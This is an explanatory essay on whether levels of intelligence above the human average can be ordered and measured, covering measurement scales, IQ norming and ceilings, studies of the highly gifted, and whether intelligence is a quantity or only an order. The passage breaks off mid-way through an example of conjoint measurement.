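# Levels of intelligence above the human average, and whether they can be measured

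## What does it mean to say that intelligence comes in levels?

A level of intelligence is a place in an ordering of minds or mental abilities. Philosophers long ago ranked animals by their faculties, and psychologists have sorted children into levels since the first intelligence tests in 1905. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now discuss machines that might be one or more levels above humans. If one mind is a level above another, it is more intelligent, but we can't tell from the word "level" alone how much more intelligent it is, or whether anything could come between the two.

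Popular writing usually means more by a level of intelligence. Tim Urban, on his blog Wait But Why (2015), drew the intelligence of living things as a staircase, with ants far below us, chimpanzees not far below us, and further steps above us that no animal occupies. He wrote that a machine two steps above us would be only slightly superintelligent, yet its lead over us would be as vast as ours over the chimpanzee. A machine on the second-highest step would stand to us as we stand to ants. Urban's chimpanzee can get used to the sight of a skyscraper but cannot grasp that humans built it, and he expected us to understand what the machine made just as poorly, even if it tried to explain. Speed matters little in this account. A chimpanzee whose brain ran thousands of times faster would still not learn to assemble an intricate model with custom tools, because it lacks the human brain's capacities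 for complex language, long-term planning and abstract reasoning. Urban also imagined the machine climbing the staircase faster and faster. It might take years to get from the chimpanzee's step to the next, then hours per step, and by the tenth step above us it might be jumping four steps every second. In a footnote he concedes that he placed the animals by rough guess, without numerical data.

### Four claims in one picture

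The staircase combines four claims. First, minds can be ordered, so that one is more intelligent than another. Second, the order has one dimension, so that every insect, person and machine has a place on the same line. Third, distances along that line have sizes, which Urban assumes when he equates the machine's lead over us with our lead over the chimpanzee. Fourth, the line rises in steps, with nothing or almost nothing between adjacent levels. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject what they call the "linear model", the view that all intelligent beings can be ranked at least roughly on one dimension. That model covers only the first two claims, so a person could accept it and still deny that the distances mean anything or that there are any steps.

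Suppose Anna has better school marks than Ben in both mathematics and languages. She is ahead of him however the two subjects are weighted. Clara has a better mark than Anna in mathematics but a worse one in languages, so which of them is ahead depends on how much each subject counts. Anna dominates Ben, meaning that she does at least as well in every subject and better in at least one. Neither Anna nor Clara dominates the other, so dominance alone cannot place all three pupils on a single scale.

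The Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness but doesn't measure the distances between them. In 1812 the geologist Friedrich Mohs ordered ten reference minerals by which could scratch which, from talc at 1 to diamond at 10. The scratch test shows that corundum (9) is harder than topaz (8) and softer than diamond, but not by how much. Later measurements showed that the steps are far from equal. A sclerometer, which measures scratch hardness, makes corundum twice as hard as topaz and diamond nearly four times as hard as corundum. August Rosiwal's method, which uses the volume of material that a scratch removes, makes diamond 140 times as hard as corundum. All three methods put these minerals in the same order and disagree only about the distances. Mohs's whole numbers don't mark natural breaks either, since garnet falls between 7 and 7.5 and emerald between 7.5 and 8.

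Temperature varies continuously, and differences in temperature can be measured. People could order bodies by heat before they could measure those differences. A thermoscope shows only which of two bodies is hotter, while a thermometer also shows by how much. *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* (2011) traces the point at which the two became distinguishable to Joseph Black's work around 1760. A continuous quantity can still have abrupt effects, as when water that warms at a steady rate turns to steam at a definite point. Something similar may be true of intelligence. Urban quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who held that the smallest increase in intelligence turns some problems from impossible to obvious. On that view, the range of problems a mind can solve could change abruptly even as its intelligence increases smoothly.

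Finally, school years are steps without measured distances between them. A pupil is in either the fifth year or the sixth, but nobody assumes that each year adds the same amount of learning. The claim about steps therefore doesn't depend on the claim about distances. Whether there are steps also affects what to expect as a system becomes more intelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that a system moving smoothly along a single scale from below the human level to above it must at some point equal the human overall. If the scale has a break there, the system could go from below to above without ever being equal.

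### What the numbers on a scale report

The psychologist S. S. Stevens introduced the names scientists still use for these distinctions. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) defined measurement as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules, and classified scales by how much the numbers can be changed without losing information. He also included a nominal scale, for numbers that are only labels, like those on football shirts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains the same types with similar examples.

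| Scale | What its numbers report | Changes that lose nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Which of two things has more | Any change that keeps the order | Mohs hardness |
| Interval | Also how one difference compares in size with another | x′ = ax + b, with a positive | Celsius, Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | Also how many times more one thing has than another | x′ = ax, with a positive | Kelvin, length, mass |

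An ordinal scale gives only the order of things, so an ant, a chimpanzee and a human could be numbered 1, 2 and 3 or, equally well, 1, 2 and 300. The claim that the human is as far above the chimpanzee as the chimpanzee is above the ant is true with the first set of numbers and false with the second, so it depends only on the choice of numbers, not on the animals. On an interval scale, differences can be compared. The rise from 30 to 60 °C is three times the rise from 0 to 10 °C, and it is still three times as large in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 54 and 18 degrees. But 60 °C is not twice as hot as 30 °C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is a convention. In kelvins, which start from a true zero, the two temperatures are about 333 and 303, so the higher is only about a tenth above the lower.

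Claims about how fast intelligence grows depend on these distinctions more than they seem to. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that intelligence cannot grow exponentially if it has no linear ordering. An ordering alone is not enough, because anyone may stretch or squeeze an ordinal axis, and the right stretching turns an exponential curve into a straight line. Telling whether growth is speeding up requires an interval scale, because it means comparing the sizes of successive differences, and calling something "twice as intelligent" requires a ratio scale.

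Stevens listed scales of intelligence among his examples of ordinal scales, beside the hardness of minerals. Later in the same paper, he described them as ordinal scales meant to approximate interval scales, with no need to define zero intelligence. Which description suits modern tests is disputed. A scale may also be ordinal only for lack of a better method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*, the procedures of Brinell, Vickers and Knoop measure hardness on ratio scales, whereas the scratch test can only rank it.

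Psychologists usually state distances between scores in standard deviations (SDs), which measure how widely a population spreads around its average. To calculate the SD, one squares each person's difference from the average, averages the squares and takes the square root. Most IQ scales set the average at 100 and one SD at 15 points, so a score of 130 is two SDs above the average. The calculation treats equal differences in score as equal differences in whatever the score measures. Stevens warned that an SD computed from ordinal scores is wrong to the extent that the intervals are unequal, but he saw no good purpose in banning a practice that often led to fruitful results. He still had doubts in 1959, when he listed standard scores (scores counted in SDs from the average) under interval scales with a question mark, in a table that *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces.

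### Three working definitions of intelligence

Ranking intelligence by level requires a definition of intelligence, and researchers do not agree on one. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, gathers many proposals, including their own, which defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. On this definition, a higher level means success at more goals or in more kinds of environments, however much time or other resources the agent uses. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter considered a proposal to add limits on time and other resources to the definition and called the addition either superfluous or wrong.

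The AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence in 2019 as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalizing from them (quoted in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, 2026). *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes this as a break with rival definitions, which share the assumption that intelligence is a quantity of performance. The benchmark paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) applies Chollet's idea by counting the moves a player needs to solve an unfamiliar environment on first contact and comparing the count with that of human players.

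The two definitions can rank the same learners in opposite orders. If one learner picks up a new game in twenty moves and then plays it fairly well, while another needs two million practice moves but then never loses, the second ranks higher by achievement and the first ranks far higher by efficiency. So a claim that some machine is "above" a person may be true under one definition and false under the other, even before we ask how far above it is or whether the difference comes in steps. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) compares five definitions, including these two, and argues that an agent with motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes and the ability to learn from experience counts as intelligent under all of them. Even if that is right, definitions that agree on whether something is intelligent may still disagree on which of two things is more intelligent.

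Psychology's oldest working definition of intelligence is what tests of reasoning, vocabulary, memory and similar skills measure. The definition is more than circular because people who do well on one such test tend to do well on the others, even when the tests have little visible in common, such as defining words and completing patterns. Factor analysis is a statistical method that looks for a small number of underlying variables that would account for the correlations between the tests. The variable that sums up the shared tendency is called the general factor, or *g*. It is the main reason for treating intelligence as one dimension within the human population.

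The general factor comes from differences between people. If everyone had identical scores, there would be no correlations from which to extract it, however clever everyone was. The factor describes a pattern in a population, and a correlation that holds among humans need not hold among other kinds of mind. Chilson and Schwitzgebel write that skill at IQ-test puzzles correlates, at best, with a particular type of cognitive capacity in one species.

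### Minds above ours before the staircase

People imagined superhuman minds long before they imagined machines that could have them. Aristotle ranked living things by their faculties: plants grow and reproduce, animals also perceive, and humans also reason. Medieval Christian writers extended the ranking upward through orders of angels to God. This ladder of nature, the *scala naturae*, ranked beings along a single dimension and included some above humans.

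It was less clear whether the levels were truly separate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leibniz held that all natural change happens by degrees, passing through every value in between, and he applied this principle of continuity to the intensity of conscious states as well as to length and duration. The question of how far apart levels are also has medieval precedents. Aristotle had taught that qualities such as paleness can be greater or less but not equal, and philosophers of the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries argued over what a difference of degree consists in. Duns Scotus held that a quality becomes more intense by the addition of smaller degrees of itself. If he was right about a quality, its degrees have parts that one could at least hope to count.

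The French psychologist Alfred Binet introduced the word "level" to intelligence testing. His *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* (1905) set out to measure a child's intellectual capacity in order to learn whether the child was normal or, in the language of the time, retarded. Binet regarded judgment, or good sense, as the fundamental faculty, and the other intellectual faculties seemed to him of little importance beside it (New Learning Online, *Binet's Intelligence Test*). In 1908 he and his colleague Théodore Simon arranged their tasks by age, from three to thirteen. A child who managed the tasks typical of seven-year-olds, but no harder ones, was at the level of seven. The scale ordered the levels and named them by age, but it did not require the seventh year to bring as much growth as the fourth. Because it stopped at thirteen, it could not place an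 adult of above-average intelligence, let alone anything beyond human.

The modern form of the idea came from mathematicians who worked on early computers. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that once machine thinking had begun, it would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) lists this remark among the forerunners of later arguments about superintelligence. Turing's colleague, the statistician I. J. Good, defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as "a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. He called the result an intelligence explosion and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention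 humans need to make. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of such machines, quotes the passage.

Good's definition assumes little. It compares machine and human activity by activity and requires the machine to be better at every one, so it needs no common scale for weighing chess against poetry. "Far surpass" implies some notion of distance within each activity, though Good gave no unit for it. The definition does not divide intelligence into levels. It compares the machine with the cleverest person at each activity, a much higher bar than the average person.

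### What "several levels above the human average" needs

Some people who speak of levels of intelligence today accept only part of the idea. The companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superintelligence, answers no to the question *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* But the same page refers to levels that AI has not reached, and to a "clear and qualitative gap" between humans and chimpanzees. This view rejects a single dimension of intelligence but still places minds in order, with something close to a step between chimpanzees and humans.

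Calling a mind "several levels above the human average" requires that levels of intelligence have an order. It also requires a single dimension, unless the mind dominates the average person, so that every way of weighting the abilities ranks it higher. The average can be a median, which doesn't require equal intervals as a mean does. As Stevens noted, the person in the middle stays there under any change of numbers that preserves the order. With several dimensions and no agreed weights, however, each ability would have its own median, and there would be no single median person.

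Saying that a machine is "several" levels above us implies that levels can be counted. One way to count them is by rank: if three machines rank above us, the highest is three levels up. This requires only an order, but the count depends on which minds are in the ranking. Adding a machine between two of the others turns three levels into four, even though none of the original minds has changed. For the number to describe the minds themselves, there must be either a unit of distance, so that levels are amounts, or real breaks between levels, which can be counted whatever their size. Either is enough on its own, but Urban's comparison, in which two steps up equal the distance from chimpanzee to human, needs both.

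## What does a score far above the average say about a person?

People usually use IQ points to say how much more intelligent one person is than another. Psychologists have defined the IQ point in two ways since Binet's time, and the same high score means different things under the two definitions.

### From mental age to rank

Binet's scale gave a child a mental age. In 1912 the German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing it by the child's actual age, and the American psychologist Lewis Terman later multiplied the result by 100 to get rid of the decimals:

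ratio IQ = 100 × mental age ÷ actual age

A child of 10 who performs like an average child of 12 scores 120, and a child of 5 who performs like an average child of 10 scores 200. The score is a ratio of ages, so it shows only how early the younger child reached that level of performance, not that she is twice as intelligent as her classmates.

The ratio of mental age to actual age doesn't work for adults. Average performance on most reasoning tests stops rising by about age twenty, so there is no age at which the average person performs as well as a brilliant thirty-year-old, who therefore has no mental age. Even among children, the ratios vary more at some ages than at others, so a score of 130 could be rarer at six than at twelve.

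David Wechsler's adult test of 1939 used the deviation IQ instead, and nearly all tests now do the same. The publisher first gives the test to a norm sample, a group that represents the population at each age. When someone takes the test later, the publisher's tables show what proportion of the norm sample of that age had a lower raw score. The next step is to find the point on a bell curve (the normal distribution) with the same proportion of its area below it. If that point lies z SDs above the average, then

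deviation IQ = 100 + 15z

A test's publisher converts a raw score that beats 84% of the norm sample to a deviation IQ of 115, one standard deviation above the average, and a score that beats 97.7% to 130, two standard deviations above. The conversion uses only the order of the raw scores, and the distances between IQs come from the bell curve that the publisher assumes. If the best reasoner in a country became far better, her deviation IQ would not change, because she already outranked everyone.

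### How rare each score is

Since a deviation IQ restates a rank, every score implies a rarity. On an exact bell curve, and with about 8.2 billion people alive, the figures are these:

| IQ | SDs above the average | People at or above it | Expected number alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 | 187 million |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 | 11 million |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 31,600 | 260,000 |
| 175 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 2,350 |
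| 195 | 6.3 | 1 in 8 billion | 1 |

A 15-point increase changes a score's rarity much more near the top of the scale. A score of 145 is about 17 times as rare as 130, while 175 is about 110 times as rare as 160. A score of about 195 corresponds to the highest rank among everyone alive. A score of 210 would belong to one person in roughly nine trillion, a thousand times as many people as are alive, so it cannot describe anyone's rank among living people. A deviation IQ could not show whether a machine outperformed every living person narrowly or by a vast margin, because the machine would rank first either way.

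The rarities also hold only for an SD of 15. Some older tests set the SD at 24, so a score of 148 on those tests ranks the same as 130 on a modern one. Ratio IQs don't fit the table, which is one reason to distrust lists of historical geniuses with scores near 200.

### Where the tests run out

Intelligence tests stop measuring reliably long before scores reach 195. The simplest ceiling is a perfect score, since two children who solve every puzzle get the same result even if one could have solved much harder ones.

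The size of the norm sample causes problems at lower scores. The fifth edition of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children (WISC-V) has a norm sample of 2,200 children aged 6 to 16, an average of 200 for each year of age. Among 200 children, the bell curve predicts four or five with an IQ of 130 or more. The chance that the group includes anyone at 145 or more is only about one in four. A publisher would need about 158 such groups to expect a single child at 160 or more, so nobody can establish that child's rank by counting. *Extended Norms* (Raiford, Courville and colleagues, 2019) reports that only 16 children in the whole norm sample reached 150 on any composite, a score that combines several subtests.

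Raiford and colleagues extended the WISC-V's scale upward at the request of the National Association for Gifted Children. Subtest scores average 10 with an SD of 3, and the regular tables stop at 19, three SDs above the average. The extended tables continue to 28 for subtests and to 210 for composites. To build them, the researchers combined the norm sample with 108 highly gifted children, aged 9.6 on average, whose results psychologists had sent in. About 43% of these children got a higher full-scale IQ (the composite for the whole test) from the extended tables, but the average gain was only 1.4 points. The highest full-scale IQ in the group rose from 156 to 162. The highest score on any composite was 180, in verbal comprehension, where the regular tables had given no child more than 155.

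The printed scale extends 48 points above the highest full-scale IQ in the gifted group, and it becomes very coarse near the top. In Matrix Reasoning, a subtest in which children complete visual patterns, a child of eleven and a half who earns 31 of the 32 possible points gets an extended score of 24, while one who earns all 32 gets 27. One more pattern raises the score by a full standard deviation, which at that level is supposed to mean a very large difference in rarity.

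The verbal score of 180 is also odd. Under the bell curve, only one child in 20 million should score that high. The United States has roughly 45 million children between 6 and 16, so only two or three in the whole country should score that high on any one composite, yet one turned up in a group of 108. The psychologists were looking for exceptional children, and they may also have been lucky. But it is at least as likely that scores this high are more common than the bell curve implies.

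A very high score also tends to overstate a person's ability. Every result depends partly on luck, such as a good night's sleep or a lucky guess. Far more people have an ability below 160 than above it, so a score of 160 comes from good luck more often than bad. When people who scored 160 take a second test, their average falls towards 100, an effect called regression to the mean. If the two sets of scores correlate at r, the expected second score is 100 + r × (first score − 100). With a correlation of 0.9, people who first scored 160 average 154 on the second test, and with 0.7 they average 142.

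During childhood, real changes in ability add to this effect. Dolan (2025), in *Most children identified as gifted at age 7*, reports on research in which most children in the high group at seven were no longer in it in adolescence. *Developmental changes in high cognitive ability children* warns that early labels such as "gifted" are usually poor predictors of later performance.

Some amateur tests use extremely hard problems to get past the ceiling. The best known is Ronald Hoeflin's Mega Test, which the magazine *Omni* printed in 1985 and which was supposed to pick out one person in a million, an IQ of about 171. People worked on it at home, without supervision or a time limit, so some may have had help. They were also readers who chose to take it because they enjoyed such puzzles, not a representative sample of the population. Hoeflin had to estimate their rank in the population from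 the scores they reported on other tests, which have the ceilings his test was meant to overcome. David Redvaldsen reanalysed the Mega Test and Hoeflin's later Titan Test in 2020 and concluded that the official scores were too high.

Hoeflin also founded several societies for people with high IQs. Mensa, the largest such society, admits the top 2% of the population, Intertel the top 1% and the Triple Nine Society the top 0.1%. Each society's founders chose its cut-off, so the cut-offs are not evidence of separate levels of intelligence. An applicant who just misses a cut-off may have answered only one fewer question correctly than an applicant who just passes.

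### Does more ability still matter at the top?

In *Intellectual Precocity* (2021), the psychologists Lubinski and Benbow reject the view, popularised by Malcolm Gladwell's bestseller *Outliers* (2008), that IQ brings no measurable advantage in life beyond about 120. If that view is right, the highest scores show little more than who is best at tests. Lubinski and Benbow say that over a third of the range of ability lies within the top 1%, but this fraction is meaningful only if the units of the scale are equal. Their other evidence doesn't depend on that assumption, because it compares what people in different parts of the top 1% went on to do.

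Comparing people within the top 1% is difficult because most ability tests bunch them together near the maximum score. Outcomes such as patents and professorships are also rare and take decades to arrive, so a study needs a large sample and a long follow-up. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, led by Lubinski and Benbow, meets these conditions better than any other study. It follows more than 5,000 people identified by talent searches between 1972 and 1997. Before they turned 13, they took the SAT, an American college entrance exam for students about five years older. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* (Robertson et al., 2010) reports that a score of 390 on the mathematical part was enough for the top 1% at that age, while the maximum was 800. The exam could therefore spread the top 1% over about 400 points.

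Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005) split this top 1% into quarters by score and compared the highest quarter with the lowest. The 1,975 people in the study had taken the exam in the 1970s, and the comparison covered their lives to about age 33. The top quarter had earned significantly more doctorates in mathematics and science, more patents and more tenured posts at the top 50 American universities. RIOT IQ's *Is very high intelligence more beneficial than moderately high intelligence?*, a page by a company that sells an IQ test, cites Lubinski (2009) for the size of the advantage. The odds of a doctorate were 3.56 times as high in the top quarter as in the bottom one, those of a patent 3.01 times and those of an income in the top 5% 2.31 times. When an outcome is common, the ratio of the odds is much larger than the ratio of the probabilities. If 20% of the bottom quarter had doctorates, odds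 3.56 times as high would mean 47% of the top quarter did, a little over twice the share.

Better degrees alone don't seem to explain high scorers' patents. In *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) grouped 1,586 people from the top 1% by their highest degree. Among holders of bachelor's degrees, master's degrees and doctorates alike, the share with at least one patent or scientific publication rose with their childhood scores.

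The study's most selective group scored in the top 1 in 10,000, which corresponds to an IQ of about 156. Its members had reached 700 on the mathematical part of the SAT or 630 on the verbal part before the age of 13. *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) followed up 380 of them at an average age of 33.6 and compared their rate of earning doctorates (including degrees in medicine and law) to the rates in three groups from the top 1%. About 1% of the general population earns a doctorate.

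| Group | People | Men with doctorates | Women with doctorates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1%, Terman's study, from 1920 | 1,528 | 27% | 4% |
| Top 1%, Project Talent, from 1960 | 1,005 | 30% | 5% |
| Top 1%, precocious youth, 1970s | 1,975 | 28% | 24% |
| Top 1 in 10,000, precocious youth, early 1980s | 380 | 52% | 54% |

Among people of roughly the same generation, the doctorate rate about doubled between the top 1% and the top 1 in 10,000. Lubinski and colleagues also compared the 380, who had been picked out by a single exam before they were 13, with 586 students at leading American graduate schools in science, mathematics and engineering. More of the graduate students held patents (26.6% against 14.5%), as expected from their fields. But the 380 were as likely to hold tenure-track posts at the top 50 universities, and far more likely to earn at least $250,000 a year. A talent search at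 Duke University found a second group from the top 1 in 10,000, who also did well, though not as well as the first. By the age of 40, 37% of its 259 members had doctorates, 7.5% had tenure and 9% had patents (Medical Xpress, 2016).

The women's column in the table shows how much these outcomes depend on opportunity. Women of the same rank earned doctorates six times as often in the 1970s cohorts as in Terman's. Because doctorate rates can change this much without a matching change in ability, they can't measure how far the top 1 in 10,000 stand above the rest of the top 1%. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of ability. Children who did well in the talent searches could attend summer programmes that covered a full high school course in three weeks, and children who enter such searches probably have ambitious parents or teachers. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with a threshold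 at 120, since everyone in the study was well above it.

Studies of ordinary populations support the same conclusion. *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* used four representative studies of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain to test whether ability stops helping, or even does harm, above some point. Higher ability in youth was associated with better results on most measures of work, education, health and social life. Most of the relationships were either close to a straight line or too weak to matter, and hardly any curved enough to matter in practice. However, such samples include too few people at the extremes to show much about them. By the bell curve, only about 66 of the 48,558 would have IQs of 145 or more, and one or two would reach 160.

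### High earners and admired leaders

Two widely reported studies seem to contradict these results. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) linked the wages of 59,000 Swedish men to their scores on a compulsory military test. Average ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one SD above the population average. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in wages. According to Linköping University (2023), where Keuschnigg works, the men had taken the test at 18 or 19, and the top 1% earned twice as much as those in the top 2 to 3%. One of the researchers told the University of Amsterdam (2023) that luck and social background probably play a large part at such high wages.

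The study measures how able high earners are, rather than how much very able people earn. There are about 55 times as many people with IQs around 115 as around 145. Even if the people at 145 had twice the chance of a top income, those at 115 would outnumber them among top earners by about 27 to 1. High earners can therefore have a modest average IQ even if extra ability improves each person's chances of a top income.

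The Swedish test also has a low ceiling. It sorts conscripts into nine bands, and according to *Cognitive Ability in Late Adolescence and Disability Pension in Middle Age*, the top band covers everyone above an IQ of about 126, so a man at 130 and a man at 160 get the same result. The ceiling could hide differences among the most able earners, but it doesn't explain why the share of men in the top band falls among the highest earners in Sweden.

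Finnish data contradict the plateau. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, a draft he labelled very preliminary, the economist Terviö (2023) used military test scores and earnings for several hundred thousand men. Below the top tenth of earners, the Finnish and Swedish curves look very similar. Above it, the Finnish curve gets steeper, and 29% of the men in the top 1% of earnings belong to the highest of the nine test bands. When Terviö grouped men by ability instead, average earnings rose with ability all the way up, and slightly faster near the top. He considered whether differences in how the two countries define earnings, or in how seriously conscripts took the test, could explain the discrepancy, but called it a mystery. Because the results from two such similar countries disagree, the Swedish plateau is weak evidence for a general limit.

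The other study, *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017), collected leadership ratings of 379 middle managers from their subordinates, peers and superiors. Of these managers, 171 also had scores on the Wonderlic, a 12-minute intelligence test. Ratings of good leadership rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120 and then declined, and the downward slope was statistically significant by 128.

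Simonton had predicted a peak of this kind in 1985. He assumed that people can follow a leader who is up to about one SD more intelligent than they are, but not one further above them, and that anyone more intelligent than the leader is a potential critic. Let x be the leader's distance above the group's average in SDs, and Φ(x) the share of the group below that point. The share who can follow the leader is Φ(x) − Φ(x − 1), the share of potential critics is 1 − Φ(x), and the leader's influence depends on the difference:

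influence = Φ(x) − Φ(x − 1) − [1 − Φ(x)]

This is greatest at x = ½ + ln 2, or about 1.2 SDs above the group's average. Antonakis and colleagues put the average of the managers' groups at about 106, which gave a predicted peak of 124. Sampling error could explain the difference between the predicted and observed peaks.

The result depends on a small number of very able people. If the managers' scores followed a bell curve, only about ten of the 171 reached 128. The researchers also fitted a parabola, which must fall after its peak, so they could not have found a plateau. Most importantly, the ratings reflect how leaders appear to others. Antonakis and colleagues stress that highly intelligent leaders may be effective without seeming so. They cite Simonton's work on American presidents, in which estimated intelligence correlated at 0.55 with historians' ratings of performance. The best IQ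 for a leader also depends on the group's average, and the same formula gives about 148 for a team averaging 130.

### Does the general factor weaken at high ability?

An IQ sums up a person well only if that person's abilities rise and fall together. Charles Spearman, who discovered the general factor, suspected in the 1920s that abilities are less closely linked in people of high ability. Psychologists now call this Spearman's law of diminishing returns, because he compared it to the economists' law. Perhaps a general weakness holds back every skill in people of low ability, while able people differ mainly in their particular strengths. Deary, Kellaghan and colleagues (1996) write that the general factor accounts for over half of the reliable variation in test scores in the population as a whole. If Spearman was right, that share should be smaller among strong performers than among weak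 ones.

Researchers can test whether the general factor weakens as ability rises by dividing people into a more able and a less able group and comparing how strongly the subtests correlate in each. Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel did this in 1989 with the norm samples of two Wechsler tests and found the strongest correlations in the groups with the lowest IQs. Diego Blum and Heinz Holling pooled the available studies in 2017 and found that, on balance, the general factor does weaken.

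This method can produce false results. Dividing people by their total score changes the correlations between the parts of that score, so Deary, Kellaghan and colleagues grouped over 10,500 Irish pupils by a single ability, such as verbal or numerical skill. A subtest that is too easy for the able group can also distort the results, because most of the group scores near the maximum and the small differences that remain correlate only weakly with other scores. Researchers often find an effect, but these problems make its size much less certain.

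People with extreme scores tend to have uneven profiles, even if the general factor is as strong at the top as elsewhere. When two abilities correlate at 0.5, people four SDs above the mean in one average only two SDs above it in the other. The 108 gifted children in the WISC-V study averaged about 143 in verbal comprehension but 113 in processing speed, a difference of two SDs. If the general factor also weakens at the top, profiles are even more uneven. Two people who both score 155 may then have very different abilities, and one is less likely to outscore the other in every ability.

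### Is there a step within the human range?

Deviation IQs are based on rank, so they could not reveal a step in ability even if there were one. Suppose people fell into two clusters with a wide gap in ability between them. The best person in the lower cluster and the weakest in the upper one would still have neighbouring ranks, so the norming procedure would give them nearly the same IQ. Because the method produces a smooth curve of scores either way, evidence for a step has to come from elsewhere.

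If there were a step at a particular score, some measure of what people achieve should jump suddenly there, and none of these studies shows one. Park and colleagues found that the share of people with patents or publications rose with the early score at every level of education. The groups in such studies are broad enough to hide a small jump, but the studies show no sign of a score above which people can do a whole class of things that those just below it cannot.

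Simonton's limit on comprehension comes closest to the popular idea of a higher level, because it means that people can fail to understand someone far enough above them. But he assumed the limit rather than measuring it, and it depends on the gap between two people, not on a fixed score. Someone at 100 might not understand a speaker at 130, while someone at 115 could understand that speaker and explain the point to the person at 100.

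## Is intelligence a quantity or only an order?

Deviation IQs only restate ranks. Even a better test could not measure how far apart people are in intelligence unless intelligence comes in amounts, as length and weight do. Most psychologists who design tests assume that it does. In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008), the psychologist Joel Michell argues that they have never seriously tested this assumption, and that all they observe directly is an order.

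### Binet's hierarchy

Alfred Binet called his intelligence scale "a classification, a hierarchy among diverse intelligences", and did not claim that it measured intelligence as one measures a line. He thought that intellectual qualities could not be compared by laying one on top of the other, as two boards can. According to *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders* (Michell, 2012), Lewis Terman, who adapted the scale for American use, underlined the quoted phrase and wrote "meaning?" beside it.

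Binet added that in practice the classification was as good as a measure. That was true for his purpose, because a school looking for children who need help only has to know who is furthest behind. Although claims about the size of a gap require more than an order, Michell agrees that most practical decisions based on test scores do not.

### Orders without distances

Michell thinks measurement is possible only where differences are all of one kind, as they are with length. A metre is the same length whether one adds it to ten metres or to a hundred. Two lengths can differ only in amount, and the difference between them is itself a length, which one can compare with other differences.

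In some orders, the degrees have a definite sequence, but the differences between them differ in kind and so have no sizes to compare. Michell calls this a heterogeneous order. He borrows an example from Immanuel Kant, in which the concepts human, primate, mammal, vertebrate and animal run from the most specific to the most general. What sets humans apart from other primates differs in kind from what sets primates apart from other mammals, and neither difference is larger than the other or equal to it. Prison security may be another case. One prison may be more secure than a second because it has a higher wall, and the second more secure than a third because it has better guards.

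The mathematician Otto Hölder stated the conditions for a quantity in 1901, and Michell uses them to separate quantity from order. Levels form an order if, of any two different levels, exactly one is above the other, and if a is above c whenever a is above b and b is above c. To form a quantity, it must also be possible to add them. Whenever a is above b, there must be an amount c such that a = b + c, which an order alone doesn't guarantee. Adding one amount to another must always give something larger, and a + b must equal b + a.

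Michell then applies the idea to ability. A mathematics test might have three problems of increasing difficulty. A pupil who can solve the first might need to learn long division to solve the second, and how to work with an unknown to solve the third. Each step requires different knowledge, rather than more of the same knowledge. If mathematical ability consists of the knowledge and strategies that people use on the problems, it is a heterogeneous order, and Michell concludes that nobody can measure it. He adds that different causal laws would then apply at different degrees of ability, so teaching that helps weak pupils might not help strong ones.

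The weak point is the assumption that ability consists of those pieces of knowledge. Michell himself observes that ice, water and steam differ in kind although temperature is a quantity, and ability might be similar. If people differ in how many things they can hold in mind at once, a problem with four parts might call for a different strategy from a problem with three. The strategies would differ in kind even though the capacity would be a number. We can't settle the matter by looking at how the problems differ, so we need other evidence that ability comes in amounts.

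### How to test for amounts

In 1964 Duncan Luce and John Tukey published a theory of conjoint measurement, a way to find evidence of amounts from orderings alone. It applies when two things jointly affect a third. Suppose that success on a problem depends on the solver's ability plus the problem's easiness, so a weaker solver can do as well on an easier problem as a stronger solver does on a harder one. Researchers can then compare gaps in ability with gaps in easiness, even though neither has a unit yet.

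This invented table gives the percentage of each group of people who solve each problem:

| Ability of group | Easy problem | Medium problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 18% | 5% |
| Middle | 73% | 38% | 12% |
| High | 88% | 62% | 27% |

The low group does better on the medium problem (18%) than the middle group does on the hard one (12%). The middle group does better on the easy problem (73%) than the high group does on the medium one (62%). If ability and easiness add up, these results mean that

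low + medium > middle + hard

middle + easy > high + medium

Now add the two lines together. "Middle" and "medium" appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves

low + easy > high + hard

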